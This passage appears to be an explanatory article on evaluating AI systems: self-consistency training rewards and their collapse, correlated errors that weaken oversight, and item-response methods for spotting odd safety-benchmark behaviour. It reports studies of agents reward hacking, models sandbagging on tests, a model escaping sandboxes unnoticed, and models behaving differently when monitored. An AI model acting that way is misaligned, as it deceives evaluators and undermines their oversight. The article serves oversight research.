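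4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks over time.

The last step lets the search recover from early mistakes. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 points with probability 61% at the first iteration and 2% at the thousandth. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

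### Keeping the labels from all being the same

If every claim has the label "true", each label is easy to predict from the others. Suppose a batch contains 50 pairs of opposite claims and, with sensible labels, the model gives each label a 90% probability. Mutual predictability is then 100 · ln 0.9 = −10.5, which the formula multiplies by 50 to get −527. If all the labels are "true", the model might give each one 99%, which contributes −50. The formula counts each of the 50 contradictions twice, so it subtracts another 100. The total is −150, which is still higher than the score for the sensible labels.

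The penalty alone can therefore be too weak. Wen and colleagues report that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them as it goes. When the researchers removed the consistency rules, the labels almost always became identical on a task that compared chatbot answers, but rarely on a test of common misconceptions.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels.

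| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

For the chatbot answers, each reference label came from one crowd worker, so ICM outperformed noisy labels there rather than ground truth. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

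Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. However, the scores came from another Claude-based reward model, which may share some of the assistant's preferences.

### The concept that fits best

The researchers also designed a task to be impossible for ICM. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun had no bearing on how the model judged poems.

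The formula rewards any concept that the model can apply consistently, whether or not it is the one the evaluator wants. Suppose that in a batch of 100 political statements, the model gives each label a probability of 95% if the labels follow political leaning, but only 80% if they follow truth. Mutual predictability is then −5.1 for political leaning and −22.3 for truth, so ICM scores the political labels higher. Requiring opposite claims to have opposite labels doesn't help, since opposite claims usually have opposite leanings too. Students exploit the same weakness in peer grading when they mark essays by length.

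Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of failure with several related methods, including a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM that repeatedly labels examples using the model's previous labels. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When the researchers added a remark to maths problems that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, perhaps because these features are less salient to the model. Combining many predictors helped in some cases but not reliably.

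ICM's errors also seem to follow the model's concepts. Wen and colleagues put labelled examples in a model's prompt, without further training. The model did better with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, an evaluator can't find ICM's errors by looking for labels that don't fit that understanding.

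*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect good results from ICM and similar methods. These methods favour behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model, which guards against overfitting a small set of labels. The strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the pretrained model's probabilities are.

### Rewarding the majority answer

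*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model directly for agreeing with itself. The name stands for *test-time reinforcement learning*, because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The training algorithm then takes 32 of the responses, gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and makes the rewarded responses more likely.

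The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a set of 500 maths problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Trained models could also outperform a majority vote among the original model's answers, which might have seemed the upper limit.

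Some of the gain on the 500 problems may come from finishing answers within the token limit. In a test with a smaller model, the untrained version correctly answered only 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so difficulty alone does not explain its errors. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training reduced that average to 624.

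Zuo and colleagues argue that the rewards are often correct even when the majority is wrong. On the AIME, the majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong responses gave scattered answers that differed from the majority answer, so they correctly received a reward of zero.

This figure can be misleading. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, 10 are correct, 17 give the same wrong answer and the other 73 are wrong in different ways. The rewards are correct for those 73 responses, but the 17 responses that earn a 1 are all wrong.

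### A right majority and a wrong one

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe how such a reward changes a model. If the majority answer has probability *p*, a full update raises it to

p · w / (p · w + 1 − p),

where *w* is greater than 1 and depends on how far the training lets the model move. Real training goes only part of the way at each step.

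Suppose a model faces two problems and *w* is 2. On problem A, it gives the correct answer 50% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. On problem B, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. On both problems, the remaining 20% of its answers are scattered.

| Updates | Average reward | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average accuracy |
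|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 67% | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% | 12% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 97% | 2% | 49% |

The reward rises equally on both problems, although the model is learning the right answer to one and the wrong answer to the other. Average accuracy rises too, so a developer who looks only at the average would see steady progress. Across many problems like these two, accuracy improves in the long run if the majority is right on more than 37.5% of them.

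He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, provided that this answer remains the majority and every update raises its probability. They also trained a model on each of 25 maths problems separately, rewarding confidence instead of agreement, though in their theory the two rewards work similarly. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in the answer it already favoured.

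This does not explain how a trained model can beat its original majority vote. One reason is that training on one problem can also change the model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, but it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

### When every answer becomes 1

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same majority reward on larger training sets and tested the model on contest problems it had not trained on. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers.

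The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1.

This failure differs from the wrong majority on problem B, because 1 was not the usual answer to most of these problems beforehand. The model had learned to give the same answer to every problem, so its answers always agreed. The majority reward is output agreement without penalty tasks. If the developers subtracted agreement between answers to different problems, a model that always answered 1 would earn 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction would not help with problem B, where the wrong answer is specific to the problem.

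He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model on the same data. They varied the training settings and tried five rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement. Some settings delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable ones, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards failed differently. A reward for the total probability of a response led to very short responses, and rewards for low uncertainty led to repetition.

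Training on a small set of problems is less likely to end in collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, its accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which every response earned the same reward and the model had nothing more to learn. With a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems, so it is rewarded for finding a shortcut that works on all of them.

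### Difficulty and possible repairs

Harder problems make both failures more likely, because the majority answer is more often wrong and a constant answer is easier to learn than a solution. Zuo and colleagues divided the 500 maths problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points at the easiest level and by 17 points at the hardest.

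Shafayat and colleagues therefore tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse during three passes through these problems, even when the researchers chose them by how often the original model agreed with itself, a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But the average reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model may have had little left to learn. The researchers note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

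They also tested two other repairs. The first takes the majority labels from the original model and never updates them, so the model no longer earns a high reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Accuracy stayed stable at a similar level, but labels that start out wrong are never corrected. The second stops training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. About 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point.

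A third approach rewards rare answers so that the model keeps exploring. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large the bonus must be. Suppose 63 of 64 responses give the same answer and one differs. If the bonus is *c* times the logarithm of how rare an answer is, the lone response earns c · ln 64 and each of the others earns 1 + c · ln(64/63). The lone response earns more if *c* exceeds 1/ln 63, or about 0.24, which matches the paper's formula of 1/log(G − 1) for *G* responses. If developers add the bonus only after the usual rescaling of rewards within each group, the bonus must be two to three times as large.

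In an experiment on the 500 maths problems, such a bonus prevented collapse. The correct answer was more likely to appear among 32 responses, though someone would still have to pick it out, and a single response was less likely to be correct than with ordinary majority training. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration cannot correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike, because it leaves their order unchanged.

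Other proposals try to improve the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for using the whole distribution of answers, since a majority can reflect a systematic error. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across different views of the data. All three still depend on the models' own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external tools to check popular answers. Such checks exist only for some kinds of question, but He and colleagues also consider them more promising for long training, because a program or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model's answers change.

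### Other models make the same mistakes

Developers could compare a model with other companies' models instead of with itself. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | If wrong answers were random |
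|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. On Helm, the study's regression predicts a match rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Part of the agreement above chance must come from tempting wrong options, but an overseer who relies on agreement is misled whatever the cause.

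Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 65% of the questions, and 2% of those shared answers are wrong. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree more often, on 79% of the questions, but their agreement is less reliable because 9% of the shared answers are wrong.

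Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the example, the result is (0.792 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.40. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

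Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key and gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models improved more when they and the weaker models made different mistakes.

Studies from 2026 find the same problem in newer models and other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judged which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes the six judges worth about 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) = 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between the errors of leading models and open-weight models was only 0.07, so a mixed panel may be more informative. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose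 the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. This figure is harder to interpret because two forecasters' errors can match without either forecaster making a mistake. If both correctly give an event a 60% chance, their errors are identical whatever happens.

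Requiring stronger agreement may not remove shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When the models chose the same wrong answer, each tended to give it consistently. The sample is small, but errors like these would pass a rule that accepts only strong majorities.

### Coordination without a plan

All of these failures can occur without a model having a strategy. Models can share errors before anyone rewards them for agreement, perhaps because they learned from similar text. A model may come to answer 1 to every problem simply because each update makes the rewarded answers more common. A theorem by He and colleagues assumes only that the majority answer stays the same and that every update raises its probability, so it would also apply to a program with no information about how its answers are scored.

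A deliberate strategy would require a model to know or guess the scoring rule and choose an answer because it expects others to give the same one. A trained habit might produce identical answers, but a model with a strategy should respond differently when circumstances change. If developers announce that an expert will check the next batch, a model with a trained habit of answering 1 would probably keep doing so, while a model with a strategy would have a reason to answer honestly. This test is not conclusive, since training can also produce habits that depend on the wording of a prompt.

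The distinction also affects which remedies work. Fixed labels and penalty tasks change which habits training reinforces, but a model that deliberately coordinates could look for another rule that still earns reward, such as one based on a shared feature of the questions. Canavan and colleagues state that their tests do not cover models that might intentionally interfere with such methods.

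## Safety benchmarks: what an average hides and item patterns reveal

Each item in a safety benchmark comes with a rule for deciding whether a response is safe, so scoring doesn't require models to agree with one another. But evaluators usually publish a model's average over all the items, and two models can have the same average with very different results on individual items.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 harmful requests. Model A complies with each request 2% of the time, at random. Model B always complies with two of the requests and always refuses the other 98. Both fail 2% of the time on average, but Model B helps everyone who makes either of those two requests, every time.

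An evaluator can tell the two models apart by sending the same 100 requests twice. Model B fails the same two both times, while Model A has only about a 4% chance of failing even one request twice. Sending more requests once each doesn't separate them. If the evaluator draws 100 new requests at random from a large collection, and Model B complies with 2% of that collection, both models have the same chance of getting any given score, including a 13% chance of a perfect one.

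### Three published figures

The security company Gray Swan publishes a reward-hacking score in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. It could have cheated in 8% of the runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, which could come from a single scenario in which it cheated in a fifth of the runs.

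The tracker's front page gives one reward-hacking figure per model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment. There are only 11 environments for the 25 scenarios, so these results narrow the possibilities but don't show which is correct. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so it has the data to separate the two patterns. It keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them, but it could publish a result for each numbered scenario without describing any.

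An average also depends on the mix of items. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. If a model never cheats on standard tasks but cheats on 20% of hard ones, its average cheating rate is 2% when a tenth of the tasks are hard and 10% when half are.

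The choice of denominator can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's test runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there.

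### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, uses the whole table of which models passed which items. Its common two-parameter formula is

Pr[model passes item] = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises from there. One unit above the difficulty, a model passes 73% of the time if *a* is 1 and 95% of the time if *a* is 3. The evaluator estimates all these numbers together from the responses of many models.

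On a benchmark of harmful requests, passing usually means refusing, so "ability" is a tendency to refuse and an "easy" item is a request that nearly every model refuses.

A model with ability 0 attempts two items with discrimination 1, one at difficulty −2 and the other at +2. It passes the first with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. It therefore passes the easy item and fails the hard one with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78, and does the reverse with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014. Both results give a score of 50%. They also give the same ability estimate, because when items discriminate equally the estimate depends only on how many the model passed.

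A *person-fit statistic* measures how unusual a pattern of responses is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. One common version is

l_z = (log-probability of the actual responses − its expected value) / its standard deviation.

In the two-item example, l_z is 0.5 for the likely pattern and −3.8 for the unlikely one. The next table extends the example to ten easy and ten hard requests, with the same difficulties.

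| Requests refused | Score | Estimated ability | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy, 1 hard | 50% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 easy, 4 hard | 50% | 0 | −3.9 |
| 10 easy, 5 hard | 75% | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The second model stands out despite its ordinary score. The third may normally behave like the first but refuse more requests of every kind during a test. Its responses look like those of a stricter model, so a person-fit statistic does not flag it.

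A person-fit statistic can't separate Models A and B either if their 100 requests are equally difficult and equally discriminating, because a model that fails two requests is then equally likely to fail any pair. The statistic needs items that differ in difficulty or discrimination, and it works best when a model fails items that models of similar ability usually pass.

### What eight safety benchmarks measure

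*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-parameter formula to 192 language models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. It estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying tendencies that could explain the correlations between the benchmarks.

Three tendencies explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 47% for one:

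- *Refusal strictness* covers tests such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, measures the same tendency in reverse.
- *Truthfulness* covers a test of common misconceptions and, less obviously, one of the tests of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- *Contextual harm* covers another test of harmful requests and one about health. Models that score high on it also tend to refuse strictly.

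Some statistical criteria favoured two tendencies, so the researchers treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

A plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard therefore rewards indiscriminate refusal. If a model's refusal rate rises by ten percentage points on all three tests, it gains ten points on each of the first two and loses ten on the third. Its average rises by 3.3 points, although it has become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If a developer may release a model only when its average passes a threshold, making the model refuse more is an easy way to pass, much as a prize for the best total score can lead forecasters to report forecasts they don't believe.

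Evaluators can also use IRT to identify items they could drop. The information an item gives about a model's ability is a² · P · (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. For a model with ability 0 and items with discrimination 1, an item at difficulty 0 gives 0.25 units and an item at +2 gives 0.10. At P = 0.5, doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. An *adaptive test* uses this formula to choose each item based on the responses so far.

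Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten adaptively chosen items, with 18% to 34% less error than from ten random items. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full tests. The advantage fades as the test gets longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

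Shortening a test makes rare failures harder to find. The short test is designed to reproduce the average of the long one, but it has fewer items on which a selective failure could appear. Ten requests drawn at random from the opening example would include neither of Model B's failures 81% of the time.

### Selective and uniform changes of behaviour

*Sandbagging* usually means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. On a safety test, the corresponding worry is that a model will act more cautiously than it normally would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced this behaviour on 196 HarmBench items with a prompt that told the model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They wrote three versions of the prompt, worded as a plain instruction, a persona to adopt, and an incentive.

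The prompt applied either to every item (*uniform*) or to only some (*selective*). In the selective versions, the model was told to be cautious only in the category of harm where it normally did worst, or only after a trigger phrase. The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of ordinary models. The table shows how many runs they flagged.

| When the model was to be cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
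|---|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| On every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Person-fit detected at least 80% of selective runs under every wording but only 35% of uniform runs overall. The exact rates are uncertain because there were few runs.

A second test compares the model's estimated ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate. Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. This test flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two tests flagged 94% to 97% of runs of each type.

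The combination will flag at least as many ordinary models as person-fit does alone. If five of 100 models changed their behaviour during tests and the evaluator caught all five, about ten others would still be flagged. A flag is therefore a reason to look again, which is how the researchers use it. The comparison with the past can also mislead, because an honest update can change a model's ability, and a model that was already unusually cautious in the earlier test will show no change.

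The third test compares the model's earlier responses with new ones, item by item. It can detect when a service has quietly replaced one model with another of similar ability. A 40-item ability test failed to separate 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models, but those pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. The evaluator must first measure how much results from the same service vary between collections. Repeated collections typically differed on 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another that used a more sensitive scoring method.

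### Odd patterns with innocent causes

The two-parameter formula assumes that a model with higher ability is more likely to pass each item. Real models have strengths and weaknesses, so an unusual pattern may reflect what a model learned rather than an attempt to mislead.

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at adjective order and the other at logical deduction. Two versions of another model got 109 and 113 questions right on a 250-question task about humorous names. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

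Their method extends IRT by placing models and items on a map and lowering a model's predicted chance of success on an item as the distance between the two grows. They also estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendencies with particular correct answers. When they removed this effect from the scores, two models that were 14 correct answers apart moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

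Similar tendencies can also be a sign of sandbagging. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on 2,000 ten-option questions and measured how evenly each model used the ten answer letters. The measure, *normalised entropy*, is 1 if a model uses all the letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one.

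For Llama-3-8B, entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 and accuracy from 38% to 22%. It chose E for 51% of the questions. When Cacioli rotated the options so that every letter had new content, it still chose E for 50%. It was then right 72% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A. The model had mostly switched to favoured positions instead of working out the right answers and then avoiding them.

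The evidence comes from this one model, because the other two barely followed the instruction. The study's main planned test was inconclusive. It required the model to keep the same letter after rotation on more than half the questions, but the model did so on only 37%. Cacioli does not know how often honest models would trigger such a check. Given the tendencies that Luo and colleagues found, an evaluator should probably compare a model with its own normal use of letters. Cacioli expects the signal to weaken in more capable models, which may not need such a crude shortcut.

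This experiment and the HarmBench audit both used prompts to produce the behaviour. In an auditing game that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. According to Cacioli's summary, checks based on accuracy failed because the trained models imitated the results of weaker models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether their tests would detect a model trained to avoid them.

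### When the other models share the fault

IRT estimates an item's difficulty from how other models respond to it. Suppose a request that models should refuse would have difficulty −2 if every model responded normally, but a shared fault makes most of them comply, so the estimated difficulty is +2. For a model with ability 0, the estimated probability of failing rises from 12% to 88%. A model without the fault then looks unusual for refusing, because failure is the expected result.

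Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models had the same result, including those every model failed, because such items can't reveal differences between models. This is reasonable for ranking models but not for finding dangers they share. The leading models in the previous case did share errors, so this is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one.

The answer key may also be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to fail. They used 114 models and seven benchmarks, most of which tested preferences between answers, and compared their results with labels from GPT-5.4. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. A strong model that fails such an item may be right, but the failure still counts against it in a person-fit analysis.

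Unexpected successes can be just as informative. One model trained to rate answers agreed with the wrong keys on 78% of the mislabelled items, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that the benchmark's data may have leaked into the model's training, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the responses alone can't show which.

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on other models by having experts decide how a safe model should respond to some items. They can also keep the items that every model fails and report them separately.

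### Models that recognise a test

All the records so far come from tests, so they show a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the findings, models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

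If a model responded more cautiously to items it classified as likely tests, and it classified nearly every item that way, the change would be almost uniform, and person-fit statistics usually miss such changes. Earlier test results would help reveal it only if they came from before the model could distinguish tests from ordinary use. If only some items looked artificial, the change would be selective and easier to find.

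An evaluator could check more directly by pairing each test item with a similar request from ordinary use. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful test requests but only 90% of the matching ordinary ones. The comparison would show this gap of eight percentage points even if the test responses fitted the two-parameter formula perfectly, provided that the requests matched and the model could not tell that someone was recording both.
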